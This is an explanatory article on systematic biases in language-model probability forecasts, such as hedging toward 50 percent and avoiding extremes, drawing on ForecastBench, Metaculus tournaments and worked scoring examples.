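# Systematic biases in probability forecasts made by language models

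## How a language model's probabilities are obtained, scored and corrected

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Since about 2022, researchers have also used them to forecast. The model receives a question about the future, such as whether a named person will be president of a country on a given date, and returns the probability that the answer will be yes. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports that in 2022 models did far worse than human experts on the first large collection of such questions, but by 2024 a system that gave GPT-4 access to news was nearly as accurate as a human crowd.

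Some of the remaining errors are systematic. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) write that models "hedge too much and are too cautious". Hedging means stating a probability closer to 50 percent than the forecaster's information warrants. Their report from the investment firm Bridgewater, *AIA Forecaster*, describes a system that matched expert human forecasters on past questions. Researchers also check whether models favor "yes", avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, or change their answers when someone rewords the question.

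A systematic error in a model's probabilities can in principle be measured and removed if the outcomes of the questions are known. An outcome is coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a question with a known outcome is called "resolved". Many questions that people would like to ask a model never resolve, such as whether a war would have started without a particular treaty, or resolve too late to be useful. Any correction for these questions has to come from resolved ones, so it matters how the probabilities were obtained and what the correction does to them.

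### From question to number

A forecasting prompt normally contains the question, the resolution criteria (the rule and source that will settle the answer), the date from which the model should forecast, and some news. Small gaps in this material can look like bias. One question that Murphy reproduces asks whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date than on 26 October 2025. The prompt gives only one temperature, 14.4°C, recorded ten days before 26 October. The actual temperature on 26 October was 11.7°C, so a model that uses 14.4°C for comparison will give probabilities that are too low, even if its judgment is sound.

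Either the researcher searches for news and pastes the results into the prompt, or the model runs its own searches. In Murphy's system, the model has up to ten steps, and at each one it can search, open a page or submit a final answer. It also keeps a running probability and a list of evidence for and against. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the prompt often includes the current market price. This improves accuracy but makes bias harder to study, because a model that copies the price also copies the market's calibration. Alur and colleagues found that a model without search improved when it saw the price but still did worse than the price alone.

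Most studies use the probability that the model writes in its answer. Another method uses the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can ask for a yes-or-no answer and compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no". The two methods can give different results, and a bias in one may be absent from the other.

A single run is also a noisy measurement. Murphy ran the same system five times on whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The answers averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.20. One run went from 0.50 down to 0.05, up to 0.65 and finally to 0.28, after the model concluded that the site used static maps that take years to update. The site did not make the change in time. Bias is the error that remains after this scatter is averaged out over runs and questions.

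Finally, the software around the model can distort the recorded forecasts. Murphy's submission tool limits every forecast to between 0.02 and 0.98, so the system cannot submit 0.005 even if that is the model's estimate. Failed runs can also enter the data as 0.5. In an early test of one model, Kimi K2.5, a version of the system without the running list submitted an answer on only 6.2 percent of market attempts, and the rest defaulted to 0.5. Murphy excluded those results, which would have added a large cluster of forecasts at 0.5 that did not reflect the model's judgment.

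### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent probability happen. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the candidates. Someone who gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 percent to everyone else is less well calibrated on this small set of forecasts but more useful. The second forecaster has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

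The Brier score reflects both. For one question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is the outcome, and for a set of questions it is the average of the individual scores. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In the conclave example, the uniform forecaster scores 0.0099 and the discerning one scores 0.0085.

An invented set of ten questions shows what goes into the number. The forecaster uses only two values.

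| Forecast | Questions | Resolved yes | Share yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Eight questions went the way the forecast leaned and cost 0.16 each; two went the other way and cost 0.36 each. The mean is 0.20. The same 0.20 splits into parts:

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between forecast and share of yes. Both gaps are 0.2, so it is 0.04.
- Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of yes and the overall share, 50 percent. Both gaps are 0.3, so it is 0.09.
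- Outcome uncertainty is the overall share times one minus itself, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It belongs to the questions, and no forecaster can change it.

The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination plus outcome uncertainty: 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20. The sum is exact when every forecast in a group has the same value, and approximate when the groups are ranges such as 60 to 70 percent. Changing the 40 percent forecasts to 20 percent and the 60 percent forecasts to 80 percent, the rates at which those events happened, reduces calibration error to zero and the score to 0.16. Discrimination stays at 0.09 because each question remains in the same group. Improving it would require better information or reasoning.

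Outcome uncertainty also explains why Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable. If 12 percent of questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 12 percent every time scores about 0.106. That would look excellent next to the 0.20 above, even though the forecaster does not distinguish questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no. Some leaderboards and papers, including Murphy's, convert the score to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50 percent scores 50 on this index, and perfect forecasts score 100.

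### Slope and intercept

Corrections usually work on log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log odds are 0 at 50 percent, about 1.4 at 80 percent, −1.4 at 20 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent. The scale has no ends, so a correction can stretch or shift forecasts without pushing any of them past 0 or 1. The standard correction is a straight line:

corrected log odds = a × stated log odds + b

Platt scaling multiplies a forecast's log odds by a slope a and adds an intercept b. When b is zero and a is above 1, it only moves forecasts away from 50 percent, which the forecasting literature calls extremizing. Alur and colleagues prove that the usual formula for extremizing a group of forecasts is equivalent to Platt scaling. Some teams fix a and b in advance, and others fit them to resolved questions.

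Hedging appears as a slope above 1. In the ten invented questions, the forecaster said 40 percent where 20 percent was right, and a slope of 3.4 corrects this. Alur and colleagues use a smaller fixed slope of √3, about 1.73. A yes-lean, meaning forecasts that average higher than the share of questions that resolve yes, can appear as an intercept below 0. For example, an intercept of −0.85 corrects forecasts of 50 percent for events that happen 30 percent of the time.

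| Stated | a = 1.73, b = 0 | a = 1, b = −0.85 | a = 1.73, b = −0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 81% | 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 98% | 79% | 95% |

Yes-lean and the intercept are easy to confuse when most answers are no. Suppose a forecaster's information warrants probabilities of 5, 10 and 20 percent on three equally common kinds of question, but the forecaster hedges by exactly the amount that a slope of 1.73 would correct. The stated forecasts are then 15, 22 and 31 percent. They average 23 percent, while about 12 percent of the events happen, so the forecaster has a yes-lean of eleven points with an intercept of zero. This lean comes entirely from hedging toward 50 percent, which is above all three warranted probabilities. To distinguish such hedging from a tendency to raise the probability of whatever statement the model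 reads, a researcher needs either forecasts on both sides of 50 percent or negation pairs, in which the researcher asks a question and its exact opposite separately.

A straight line also corrects errors poorly when they occur only near 0 and 1. Suppose a model is accurate between 10 and 90 percent but gives 3 percent to events that happen 0.3 percent of the time. A slope of 1.67 would correct the 3 percent forecasts, but it would also turn accurate 30 percent forecasts into 20 percent. If ordinary questions dominate the data, the fitted slope will be near 1 and the tenfold error will remain. This error barely affects the Brier score, adding only 0.0007 per question, compared with 0.04 for saying 60 percent where 80 is right. And if the software or the model reports everything below 2 percent as 2 percent, no formula applied afterwards can distinguish one-in-fifty events from one-in-a-million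 events.

A single fitted line can also hide errors in opposite directions. Murphy reports overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on temperature questions, and tried adding a separate offset for each source. An offset shifts a source's forecasts up or down but leaves the slope the same for all sources, so it can at best partly correct over- and underconfidence. In the system's main configuration, a simple statistical routine answered the temperature questions without a language model, so the underconfidence on those questions may not be evidence about language models.

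### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence on these biases comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from time series such as share prices, economic indicators, temperatures and counts of armed conflict. According to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), dataset questions ask whether a value will be higher on a later date than it is now, at up to eight horizons from one week to ten years. In *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, its makers committed to publishing the questions and their resolutions, so outsiders can recompute a slope or an intercept.

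A bias figure pooled across market and dataset questions means little because the two kinds resolve so differently. About 12 percent of the 200 market questions that Murphy analysed resolved yes. Among the dataset questions, every one about swimmers keeping their world records resolved yes, and none about a tenfold surge in conflict did. Share prices move almost at random from week to week, so a forecast near 50 percent on a share-price question is correct, and a large number of such forecasts is not a sign of hedging.

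Murphy used a tournament for bots that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran in the second quarter of 2025. It has 113 yes-or-no questions, mostly on politics and conflict, and 22 percent of them resolved yes. The questions come without a market price, which makes them a cleaner test of a model's own judgment.

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many studies run backtests instead. They score a model on questions already resolved and try to withhold later information, but leaks are common. Paleka and colleagues point out that knowing a question has been resolved can reveal its answer. If the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 was settled by 2025, she must have died before reaching that age, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Alur and colleagues told a search service to ignore everything after July 2024, but it returned a share price from July 2025. OpenAI's open-weight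 OSS-120b looked like the best model they tried until they found that 17 percent of its news queries leaked, affecting 57 percent of the benchmark. In their main system, about 1.65 percent of search results contained leaks, with almost no effect on the score. Leaks can also distort measurements of bias, because a model that has seen the answer and states 90 percent will be right nearly every time, which looks like hedging on a calibration chart.

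Small samples are the other weakness. If a calibrated forecaster gives 30 percent to 40 separate questions, chance alone can produce about 6 to 18 yeses, or 15 to 45 percent. Estimating the share to within five points takes about 340 questions for that one forecast value. Alur and colleagues scored their system on 64 live markets and could not distinguish its performance from that of the market price. Differences in question difficulty account for 62 percent of the variation in scores in Murphy's data, and differences between methods for under 3 percent. The reported question counts also overstate the number of independent questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that ForecastBench can include the same question in several releases, and Murphy's 400 questions contain 355 distinct ones. The temperature questions come from French stations whose readings have an average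 correlation of 0.93, so a cold week in France settles many of them at once.

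## Clustering near 50 percent

Forecasts can cluster near 50 percent without any hedging, and not only on share-price questions. A forecaster who knows little should answer near 50 percent, and one who averages several conflicting answers will often end up there too. Moving forecasts away from 50 percent helps a forecaster who hedges but hurts one who knows little, so researchers have to identify the cause of the clustering before correcting it.

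### Three forecasters who say 55 percent

Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla each forecast a long list of questions, half of which resolve yes. Each gives a probability of 55 percent on half the list and 45 percent on the other half.

Ada knows almost nothing, and she says so. The events she puts at 55 percent happen 55 percent of the time.

Ben has read enough to justify forecasts of 80 percent on half of his questions and 20 percent on the rest. He dislikes being wrong in public, so he states 55 and 45 percent instead.

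Suppose a forecaster answers every question on two different days and reports the mean. If her answers swing with her mood, so that she says 80 percent one day and 30 the next on questions that deserve 55, her mean is right. But suppose instead that she reads a different file each day and forgets the previous one, much as separate runs of a model may find different articles and have no memory of each other. One file alone justifies 70 percent and the other alone justifies 40. If the files are independent and the question started at even odds, the two together justify 61 percent, but her mean is still 55.

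| Forecaster | Share of "55 percent" events that happen | Brier score as stated | Brier score if restated at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 55% | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Ben | 80% | 0.2225 | 0.1600 |
| Carla, mood | 55% | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Carla, two files | 61% | 0.2416 | 0.2382 |

Ben has the worst calibration in the table but the best score, because he is good at separating likely events from unlikely ones. A calibration curve, which plots the share of events that happened against the stated probability, shows his poor calibration. Ada's points lie on the diagonal, where the two match. Of the events Ben put at 55 percent, 80 percent happened, so that point lies well above the diagonal.

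Carla is harder to diagnose because telling her apart from Ada or Ben requires her individual answers, and many forecasting systems report only the combined number. In the mood version, her mean has the same curve and score as Ada's, although each of her single answers scores 0.31, worse than always saying 50 percent. In the two-files version, each single answer is perfectly calibrated but the mean is underconfident, so a researcher who kept only the mean would mistake her for a mild case of Ben.

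### The 2024 finding that models hedge

Early tests showed that language models forecast badly, but not why. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, report that Schoenegger and Park tested language models on tournament questions in 2023 and found them less accurate than the human crowd. Poor accuracy could come from forecasts that are too close to 50 percent, forecasts that are too extreme, or a lack of relevant knowledge.

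Halawi and colleagues first tested fourteen models without news on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms. Most scored around 0.25 or worse, no better than always answering 50 percent. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, and the crowd scored 0.149. They then built a system that searched for news and took a trimmed mean, an average that discards the most extreme values, of six forecasts. Three came from a standard GPT-4 and three from a version they had trained further on successful forecasts. This system scored 0.179.

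They noticed that the system rarely gave low probabilities on a separate set of 840 questions used for tuning. They proposed that the model hedges because of its safety training, in which developers teach a model to avoid harmful or irresponsible answers. They offered four observations in support, which vary considerably in strength.

The system was more accurate than the crowd when the crowd was unsure, but less accurate when the crowd was confident. When the crowd's forecast lay between 30 and 70 percent, the system scored 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246 (lower is better). But a forecaster that stays near 50 percent loses little accuracy on questions where even the crowd barely improves on a coin flip. The system's advantage also nearly vanished on the 914 test questions, where it scored 0.238 against the crowd's 0.240.

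The crowd also improved faster than the system as a question approached its end. On the test set, the system trailed the crowd by 0.024 over the first three of five forecasting dates and by 0.030 over all five. Halawi and colleagues attribute this to the model continuing to hedge as the evidence becomes decisive. The gap would also widen if the crowd learned the decisive news sooner.

Their third observation concerns questions on which the crowd was within five points of 0 or 1. There the system's accuracy, meaning how often its forecast fell on the correct side of 50 percent, was 7 percent higher, while its Brier score was 0.04 worse. Forecasting 20 percent for events that almost never happen would worsen the score by roughly 0.04, so the results fit a forecaster that gets the direction right but stays too close to 50 percent. The accuracy figure is odd, though. On these questions a calibrated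 crowd is already on the correct side at least 95 percent of the time, so the system could not beat it by seven points. If the comparison is instead with the system's own record on other questions, it shows only that near-certain questions are easier.

The calibration curve is the most direct evidence. Events the system put near 0 happened less often than it stated, and events it put near 1 happened more often. Ben and the two-files Carla both produce that pattern, but ignorance does not. The system's output was an average of six forecasts. The error was small, and Halawi and colleagues describe the system as well calibrated overall. They found that standard recalibration methods did not improve its score. If GPT-4 had been hedging the way Ben does, those methods should have produced a large gain.

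### Whether a shortage of bold forecasts is a calibration fault

A system can be well calibrated and still hedge. A forecaster who never goes below 10 percent has no forecasts in that range to check, and may be perfectly calibrated on the rest. A lack of low probabilities may therefore show only that the system distinguishes poorly between likely and unlikely events, and the 2024 system may have been giving its best estimate.

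That defence holds only if the forecaster had no information to support a better forecast. Eve, for example, says 55 percent on every question, although her information warrants 90 percent on half of them and 20 percent on the other half. Since 55 is the average of 90 and 20, her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score is 0.2475, the same as Ada's, but it would be 0.125 if she gave the probabilities her information warrants. She hedges more than Ben does, yet her outcomes look the same as those of someone with no information. Applying a slope to her forecasts can't help either, because any formula moves all of her 55s to the same new number.

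Some hedging cannot be identified from scores alone. When a forecaster shrinks every estimate toward 50 percent but keeps their order, a calibration curve shows the shrinkage and a slope adjustment can correct it. When a forecaster gives one safe number to questions that deserve different ones, the scores show only poor discrimination. Identifying this as hedging requires evidence other than the outcomes, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as next words, if these separate the questions better than its stated numbers do.

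Poor reasoning can also be mistaken for hedging. If a question asks whether something will happen by 30 November, and the prompt includes an article from that day reporting that nothing has happened and nothing is planned, a careful reader would estimate 2 percent. A model that answers 20 percent may be hedging a firm belief, or it may have failed to notice that no time remains. Failing to notice this would also make a system less accurate than the crowd as deadlines approach, and correcting it requires better handling of dates.

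### Bots and professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots, programs built on language models, answer some of the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters with strong records. For the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared the professionals' median with the best bot, built by software engineer Phil Godzin. Both were well calibrated. The professionals were more accurate, though the difference was just short of statistical significance, and Metaculus attributed their lead to discrimination.

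It measured discrimination by taking the average forecast on questions that resolved yes and subtracting the average on questions that resolved no. The professionals' gap was 44 percentage points and the bot's was 26. The bot also stayed closer to the middle. Metaculus sorted each side's forecasts from lowest to highest and cut them into five equal groups:

| | Lowest fifth, average forecast | Highest fifth, average forecast |
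|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 2% | 87% |
| Best bot | 7% | 76% |

The bot could have been hedging even though it was judged well calibrated. The professionals answered 122 questions, so each fifth holds about 20 to 25. If a calibrated forecaster averages 76 percent on a group that size, the share of yeses can fall between about 60 and 90 percent by chance. Multiplying the bot's log odds by 1.6 would move the averages in its lowest and highest fifths to about 2 and 86 percent, almost exactly matching the professionals' averages. A bot that hedged by that much could still have produced a calibration curve that looked fine.

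The gap in averages does not settle the question either, because hedging shrinks the gap. Ben's forecasts average 53 percent on questions that resolve yes and 47 percent on those that resolve no, a gap of 6 points. If he stated his real beliefs, the gap would be 36 points, even though he would know no more than before.

The bot's forecasts on questions that resolved yes are better evidence. They were spread roughly evenly over the whole range and averaged 50 percent. Pushing them all further from 50 percent would lower about as many as it raised, so the average would stay about the same. A forecaster that gives low probabilities about as often as high ones to events that go on to happen lacks information about those events, and making its forecasts more extreme would not supply it. The bot may also have hedged somewhat, but missing knowledge accounts for more of the gap between it and the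 professionals.

The bot's largest losses to the professionals also came from forecasts far from 50 percent. On the five questions where it lost most, it gave probabilities between 12 and 23 percent, the professionals gave between 60 and 86, and all five resolved yes. Metaculus calculates that if the bot's probabilities had been right, all five would resolve yes less than once in a thousand tries. That overstates the case against the bot, since these five are the worst of a long list, but they do show that it was sometimes confidently wrong. Another error didn't hurt its score. The bot gave Nvidia a 3 percent chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024 because it put the company's value at $1.2 trillion. The professionals knew the figure was $3.6 trillion and gave 72 percent, but the question resolved no.

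The bots had looked underconfident one quarter earlier. The bot forecast in that tournament was the median of nine bots, whereas in the last quarter of 2024 it came from a single bot. Combining forecasters who hold different information produces underconfidence, as the example of Carla and the two files shows, so the change may have come from the size of the team. Metaculus also deliberately chose more uncertain questions, so the two quarters are not cleanly comparable. Godzin's bot was itself an average of six forecasts, since he dropped the two most extreme of eight.

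Results from later tournaments are less informative about calibration because their scores do not show the direction of errors. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus reported that the bot team scored −17.7 against the professionals over 96 questions in the first quarter of 2025. Metaculus put the bots at −20.0 over 93 questions in the second quarter. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals', averaged over questions, and zero means equal accuracy. Metaculus calculates that if the right answer is 10 percent, a forecaster who says 27 percent and one who says 1.9 percent both lose about 8.9 points to one who says 10 percent.

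Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) adds that Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions from these two quarters by 0.016. That gain corresponds to removing a typical calibration error of about 13 percentage points, so the bots were not perfectly calibrated in early 2025. It does not show whether their forecasts were too close to 50 percent, too extreme or too high overall, because Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept, which can correct any of these.

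By spring 2026 the bots had almost caught up with the professionals. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the team of ten bots a score of −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Bot forecasts slightly closer to 50 percent would produce this pattern. If the professionals say 95 percent and the bots say 90, for example, the bots lose 5 points when the event happens and gain 69 when it does not. Over many questions, they would lose often by a little and win rarely by a lot. Other differences could produce the same pattern, and the median of ten bots' forecasts tends to be cautious even when the individual forecasts are not.

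### Overconfidence and underconfidence in the same systems

Murphy's Polymarket forecasts were overconfident, which suggests that hedging is not a fixed trait of language models and is at odds with the usual description of them as too cautious. He found underconfidence on temperature questions, which come from the data service DBnomics, but this may be due to his statistical routine rather than to the model.

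Scores broken down by platform cannot confirm the pattern. Halawi and colleagues found that their system trailed the crowd by 0.045 on Polymarket and by only 0.019 on Manifold, which uses play money, but either gap could come from forecasts that were too close to 50 percent or too extreme.

Professional and amateur bot makers have mostly worried about overconfidence. Metaculus reports that the maker of the eighth-placed bot in the second quarter of 2025 set a minimum and a maximum for its forecasts to avoid large losses from occasional overconfidence. Another maker blamed overconfident answers on "wrong" research. According to bot makers' advice reported by Metaculus, bots also sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain answer. Among the prize winners of autumn 2025, those who capped their forecasts tended to score higher.

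As of spring 2026, bot makers still disagreed about whether to extremize forecasts, meaning to move them away from 50 percent. One maker quoted by Wilson and Bash found that averaging runs softens bold answers, which "tend to do a little better". Metaculus expects some of the makers' advice to rest on common misperceptions, since few of them run controlled comparisons.

Both complaints can be true of the same model, which may be slightly too cautious on most questions and badly overconfident on a few where it has misread a date or a figure. These errors weigh heavily in logarithmic scores, which Metaculus uses, and less in the Brier score, where the penalty for a forecast is at most 1. A builder who looks at a bot's tournament losses will therefore see overconfidence, while a researcher who fits a line to Brier scores will call the same bot cautious.

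### One forecast in detail

A written reasoning trace seems to offer a way around this problem because it shows how the forecast changed. In a trace on a question about an ICE BofA bond index, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 put the base rate, the frequency of yes in comparable past cases, at about 61 percent. It settled on 62 percent, then lowered this to 60 percent. The question resolved yes.

If the base rate of 61 percent was right, lowering the forecast from 0.62 to 0.60 did not change its expected score, because both numbers are one point from the base rate. The change looks like hedging because it moved the forecast toward 50 percent and the answer was yes, so 0.62 would have had a lower squared error, 0.144 against 0.160. Had the answer been no, 0.60 would have scored better, at 0.360 against 0.384.

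A yes outcome is 62/60, or 1.03, times as likely under a forecast of 62 percent as under one trimmed to 60, so it should barely change anyone's opinion about which forecast was better. Separating a true rate of 62 percent from one of 60 would take about 2,300 independent questions of the same kind. A yes also doesn't show that the warranted probability was high, because events correctly forecast at 60 percent happen most of the time.

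The trace can show why o3 lowered its forecast from 0.62 to 0.60. It would be ordinary judgment if the recent data looked slightly worse than the historical record, but hedging, though by only two points, if a lower number merely seemed safer. A better test for hedging would be to collect traces in which the last step nearly always moves the forecast toward 50 percent for no stated reason, and score the forecasts from before and after that step against outcomes.

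### What might cause the clustering

Safety training is the best-known suggested explanation for the clustering, and the least tested. All fourteen models that Halawi and colleagues ran had already gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so their data include no untuned model for comparison. The hypothesis is somewhat plausible, because a developer who rewards cautious, balanced answers might well reward cautious probabilities too. Testing it would mean giving one model the same questions and the same news before and after that training, and comparing single runs. For now, the overconfident Polymarket forecasts in Murphy's study count mildly against the hypothesis, because they show that safety training does not keep a model cautious everywhere.

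Prompts are a possible cause that is easier to check. Godzin told his models that they had been overconfident in the past, which should push forecasts toward 50 percent. He also told them in the same prompt that 35 percent of Metaculus questions resolve yes and that 0.5 percent is very different from 5 percent, which should push many forecasts down and away from the middle. The bot was calibrated, as far as about a hundred questions can show, but nobody ran it without the warning. Halawi and colleagues asked their model to check for both overconfidence and underconfidence, so the design of their prompt should not have favored the middle. Bot makers may also add warnings because they have already seen their bots lose points through overconfidence, in which case a bot that ends up too cautious has been overcorrected.

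Missing information is the best-supported explanation. In the tests by Halawi and colleagues, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.206 without news and 0.186 with it (lower is better). Using their fine-tuned model lowered the full system's score to 0.179, and recalibration did not improve it. News therefore improved the score several times more than any adjustment of the stated probabilities. The bot that trailed the professionals in late 2024 is further evidence, because its forecasts for events that went on to happen were spread evenly. A model that lacks the decisive article should stay near the base rate, so when the base rate is near 50 percent, its forecast should be too.

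Averaging is the easiest cause for studies to overlook because it happens inside the system, before anyone looks at a forecast. The 2024 system trimmed and averaged six forecasts, and the underconfident bot team took the median of nine. Alur and colleagues apply their fixed slope last, after combining several runs. The need for that slope shows that the combined forecast was too close to 50 percent, but not that any single run hedged.

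## Avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1

Avoidance of extremes is a tendency not to state probabilities near 0 or 1 even when the evidence supports them. A model with this bias might be accurate over most of the scale, giving 30 percent to events that happen 30 percent of the time and 80 percent to events that happen 80 percent of the time, but give 3 percent to events that happen 0.5 percent of the time. General hedging differs in that it would also pull the 80 percent forecasts toward the middle.

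Errors near 0 and 1 can be large in odds even when they are small in percentage points. Going from 97 to 99.9 percent and going from 50 to 52.9 percent are both steps of 2.9 points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 31 and the second by about 1.12.

Alur and colleagues write that models often give a probability of 0.95 when the outcome is already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. They do not report how often this occurs, and the only example they print from the high end of the scale is a reasoning trace about a swimming record.

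### César Cielo's record

OpenAI's o3 used information up to 21 July 2024 to forecast whether Wikipedia would still list the Brazilian swimmer César Cielo as the world record holder in the 50 metres freestyle on 20 August. The model used the record's 14-year age to calculate a weekly break rate of about 0.13 percent, or one break in roughly 730 weeks. If that rate held steady, the probability of the record surviving the 30 days (about 4.3 weeks) would be 0.9987 to the power 4.3, or 99.44 percent.

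The trace does not contain that last step. The model wrote that the record had a better than 99 percent chance of surviving any random week, then cut its forecast from 98 percent to 97 "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". The steady rate implies odds of 178 to 1 that the record survives, compared with 32 to 1 for a 97 percent forecast.

But a steady rate is a poor assumption here because swimmers break records mostly at major meets, a reason the model included in its answer. The Paris Olympics, including the men's 50 metres freestyle, fell inside that month. One break in 14 years is a risk of about 7 percent a year. If a fifth of that risk falls at one big championship each year, the risk in a month with an Olympics is about 2 percent, and 98 percent was the right forecast. If half of it does, the risk is about 4 percent, and even 97 percent was slightly too high. The Olympics therefore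 justify part of the cut, and possibly all of it.

The model's other reason, the risk of a slow Wikipedia update, should mostly have raised its forecast. If someone had broken the record and the editors had been slow, the page would still have named Cielo and the question would have resolved yes. It did resolve yes, which was very likely under either forecast, 97 or 99.44 percent. The trace is good evidence that o3 sometimes trims a forecast to be safe, but weak evidence that the resulting forecast was wrong.

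### What a timid forecast costs

If an event happens, a forecaster who said 0.995 has a Brier score of 0.000025 and one who said 0.999 has a score of 0.000001, a difference of 0.000024. On ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues' system beat the median expert by 0.0034, about 140 times that difference, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is more sensitive near 0 and 1. The table shows the average loss per question from stating the wrong probability. The logarithmic losses are multiplied by 100, as in Metaculus's scores.

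| Right probability | Stated probability | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 9.2 |
| 99.4% | 97% | 0.0006 | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.00002 | 0.24 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 0.0008 | 2.6 |
| 97% | 99.9% | 0.0008 | 7.3 |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 60 percent when 80 percent is right carries 2,500 times the expected penalty of forecasting 99.5 percent when 99.9 percent is right. Under the logarithmic score, the ratio is 38. The Brier score gives the same expected penalty for forecasting 97 percent when 99.9 percent is right as for the reverse. The logarithmic score gives nearly three times the penalty for the overconfident error, which is forecasting 99.9 percent when 97 percent is right. A forecaster who is scored with the logarithmic score and unsure which of the two probabilities is right should therefore lean toward 97 percent.

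Decisions about rare disasters can depend heavily on differences in probability that barely change the Brier score. One ForecastBench question that Alur and colleagues quote asks whether, before 2025, people will widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country. An insurer that would owe $1 billion if this happened would need to charge $1 million at a probability of 0.1 percent, $5 million at 0.5 percent and $30 million at 3 percent. A model that answers 2 or 3 percent for every unlikely disaster also doesn't help anyone decide which one to prepare for.

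The choice of score can change which model looks best. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast full probability distributions for quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly stop. They used a simulated world, simulated epidemics, and real data on Covid-19, measles, housing markets and hyperinflation. More capable models did worse. Their highest estimates followed aggressive extrapolations of the growth, while their lowest estimates were the same as those of weaker models.

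A forecast given as a full distribution contains many forecasts of rare events. Suppose one model's 95th percentile for cases next month is 500,000 and another's is 5,000. The first model gives a 5 percent probability to more than 500,000 cases. If both models give 90 percent to more than 1,000 cases, a score that checks only that threshold will rate them equally. Merrill and colleagues found that scoring at a single conventional threshold failed to penalize the high estimates, and that including the tail reversed the relation between capability and accuracy on the same outputs. The models gave too much probability to an explosion in cases because they extrapolated, not because they were cautious about going near 0, though the resulting forecasts can look similar.

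Statisticians have a related concept for numerical quantities, called tail calibration. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) starts from the finding that a forecaster can be calibrated over a whole distribution and still be unreliable about extreme values, so it separately checks how often the quantity exceeds a high threshold. The equivalent for yes-or-no questions is to check the forecasts below 5 percent and above 95 percent separately, which takes many questions.

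### How many questions a check needs

Suppose a model says 3 percent for many unrelated events and the true rate is 1 percent. The number of questions needed to detect this is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.01 × 0.99)) / 0.02]² ≈ 330

The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent in a one-sided test, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real error at 80 percent. With 330 questions, about ten would resolve yes if the true rate were 3 percent, and about three if it were 1 percent. By the same formula, distinguishing 97 percent from 99.44 percent in the Cielo case would take about 200 independent questions of that kind. Distinguishing a stated 0.5 percent from a true 0.1 percent would take roughly 1,300, though the formula is rough there because it assumes more events than the few that would occur.

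Checking whether an extreme forecast is calibrated requires many questions that received about that same forecast, so the whole question set has to be several times larger. Metaculus compared bots with professionals on 99 questions in spring 2026, and 63 of these were yes-or-no questions. If a third of those 63 received forecasts of 3 percent, the chance that none of the 21 events happened would be 53 percent if the forecasts were right and 81 percent if the true rate was 1 percent. A result with no yeses would therefore do little to distinguish the two rates. Running ten models on the same questions does not help much, because all ten are scored against the same outcomes.

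The swimming questions in Murphy's data, which all resolved yes, have the same problem. Even if 50 events were independent and each had a 97 percent chance of happening, all 50 would happen 22 percent of the time. Swimming records are not independent, since many of them could be broken at the same few meets.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

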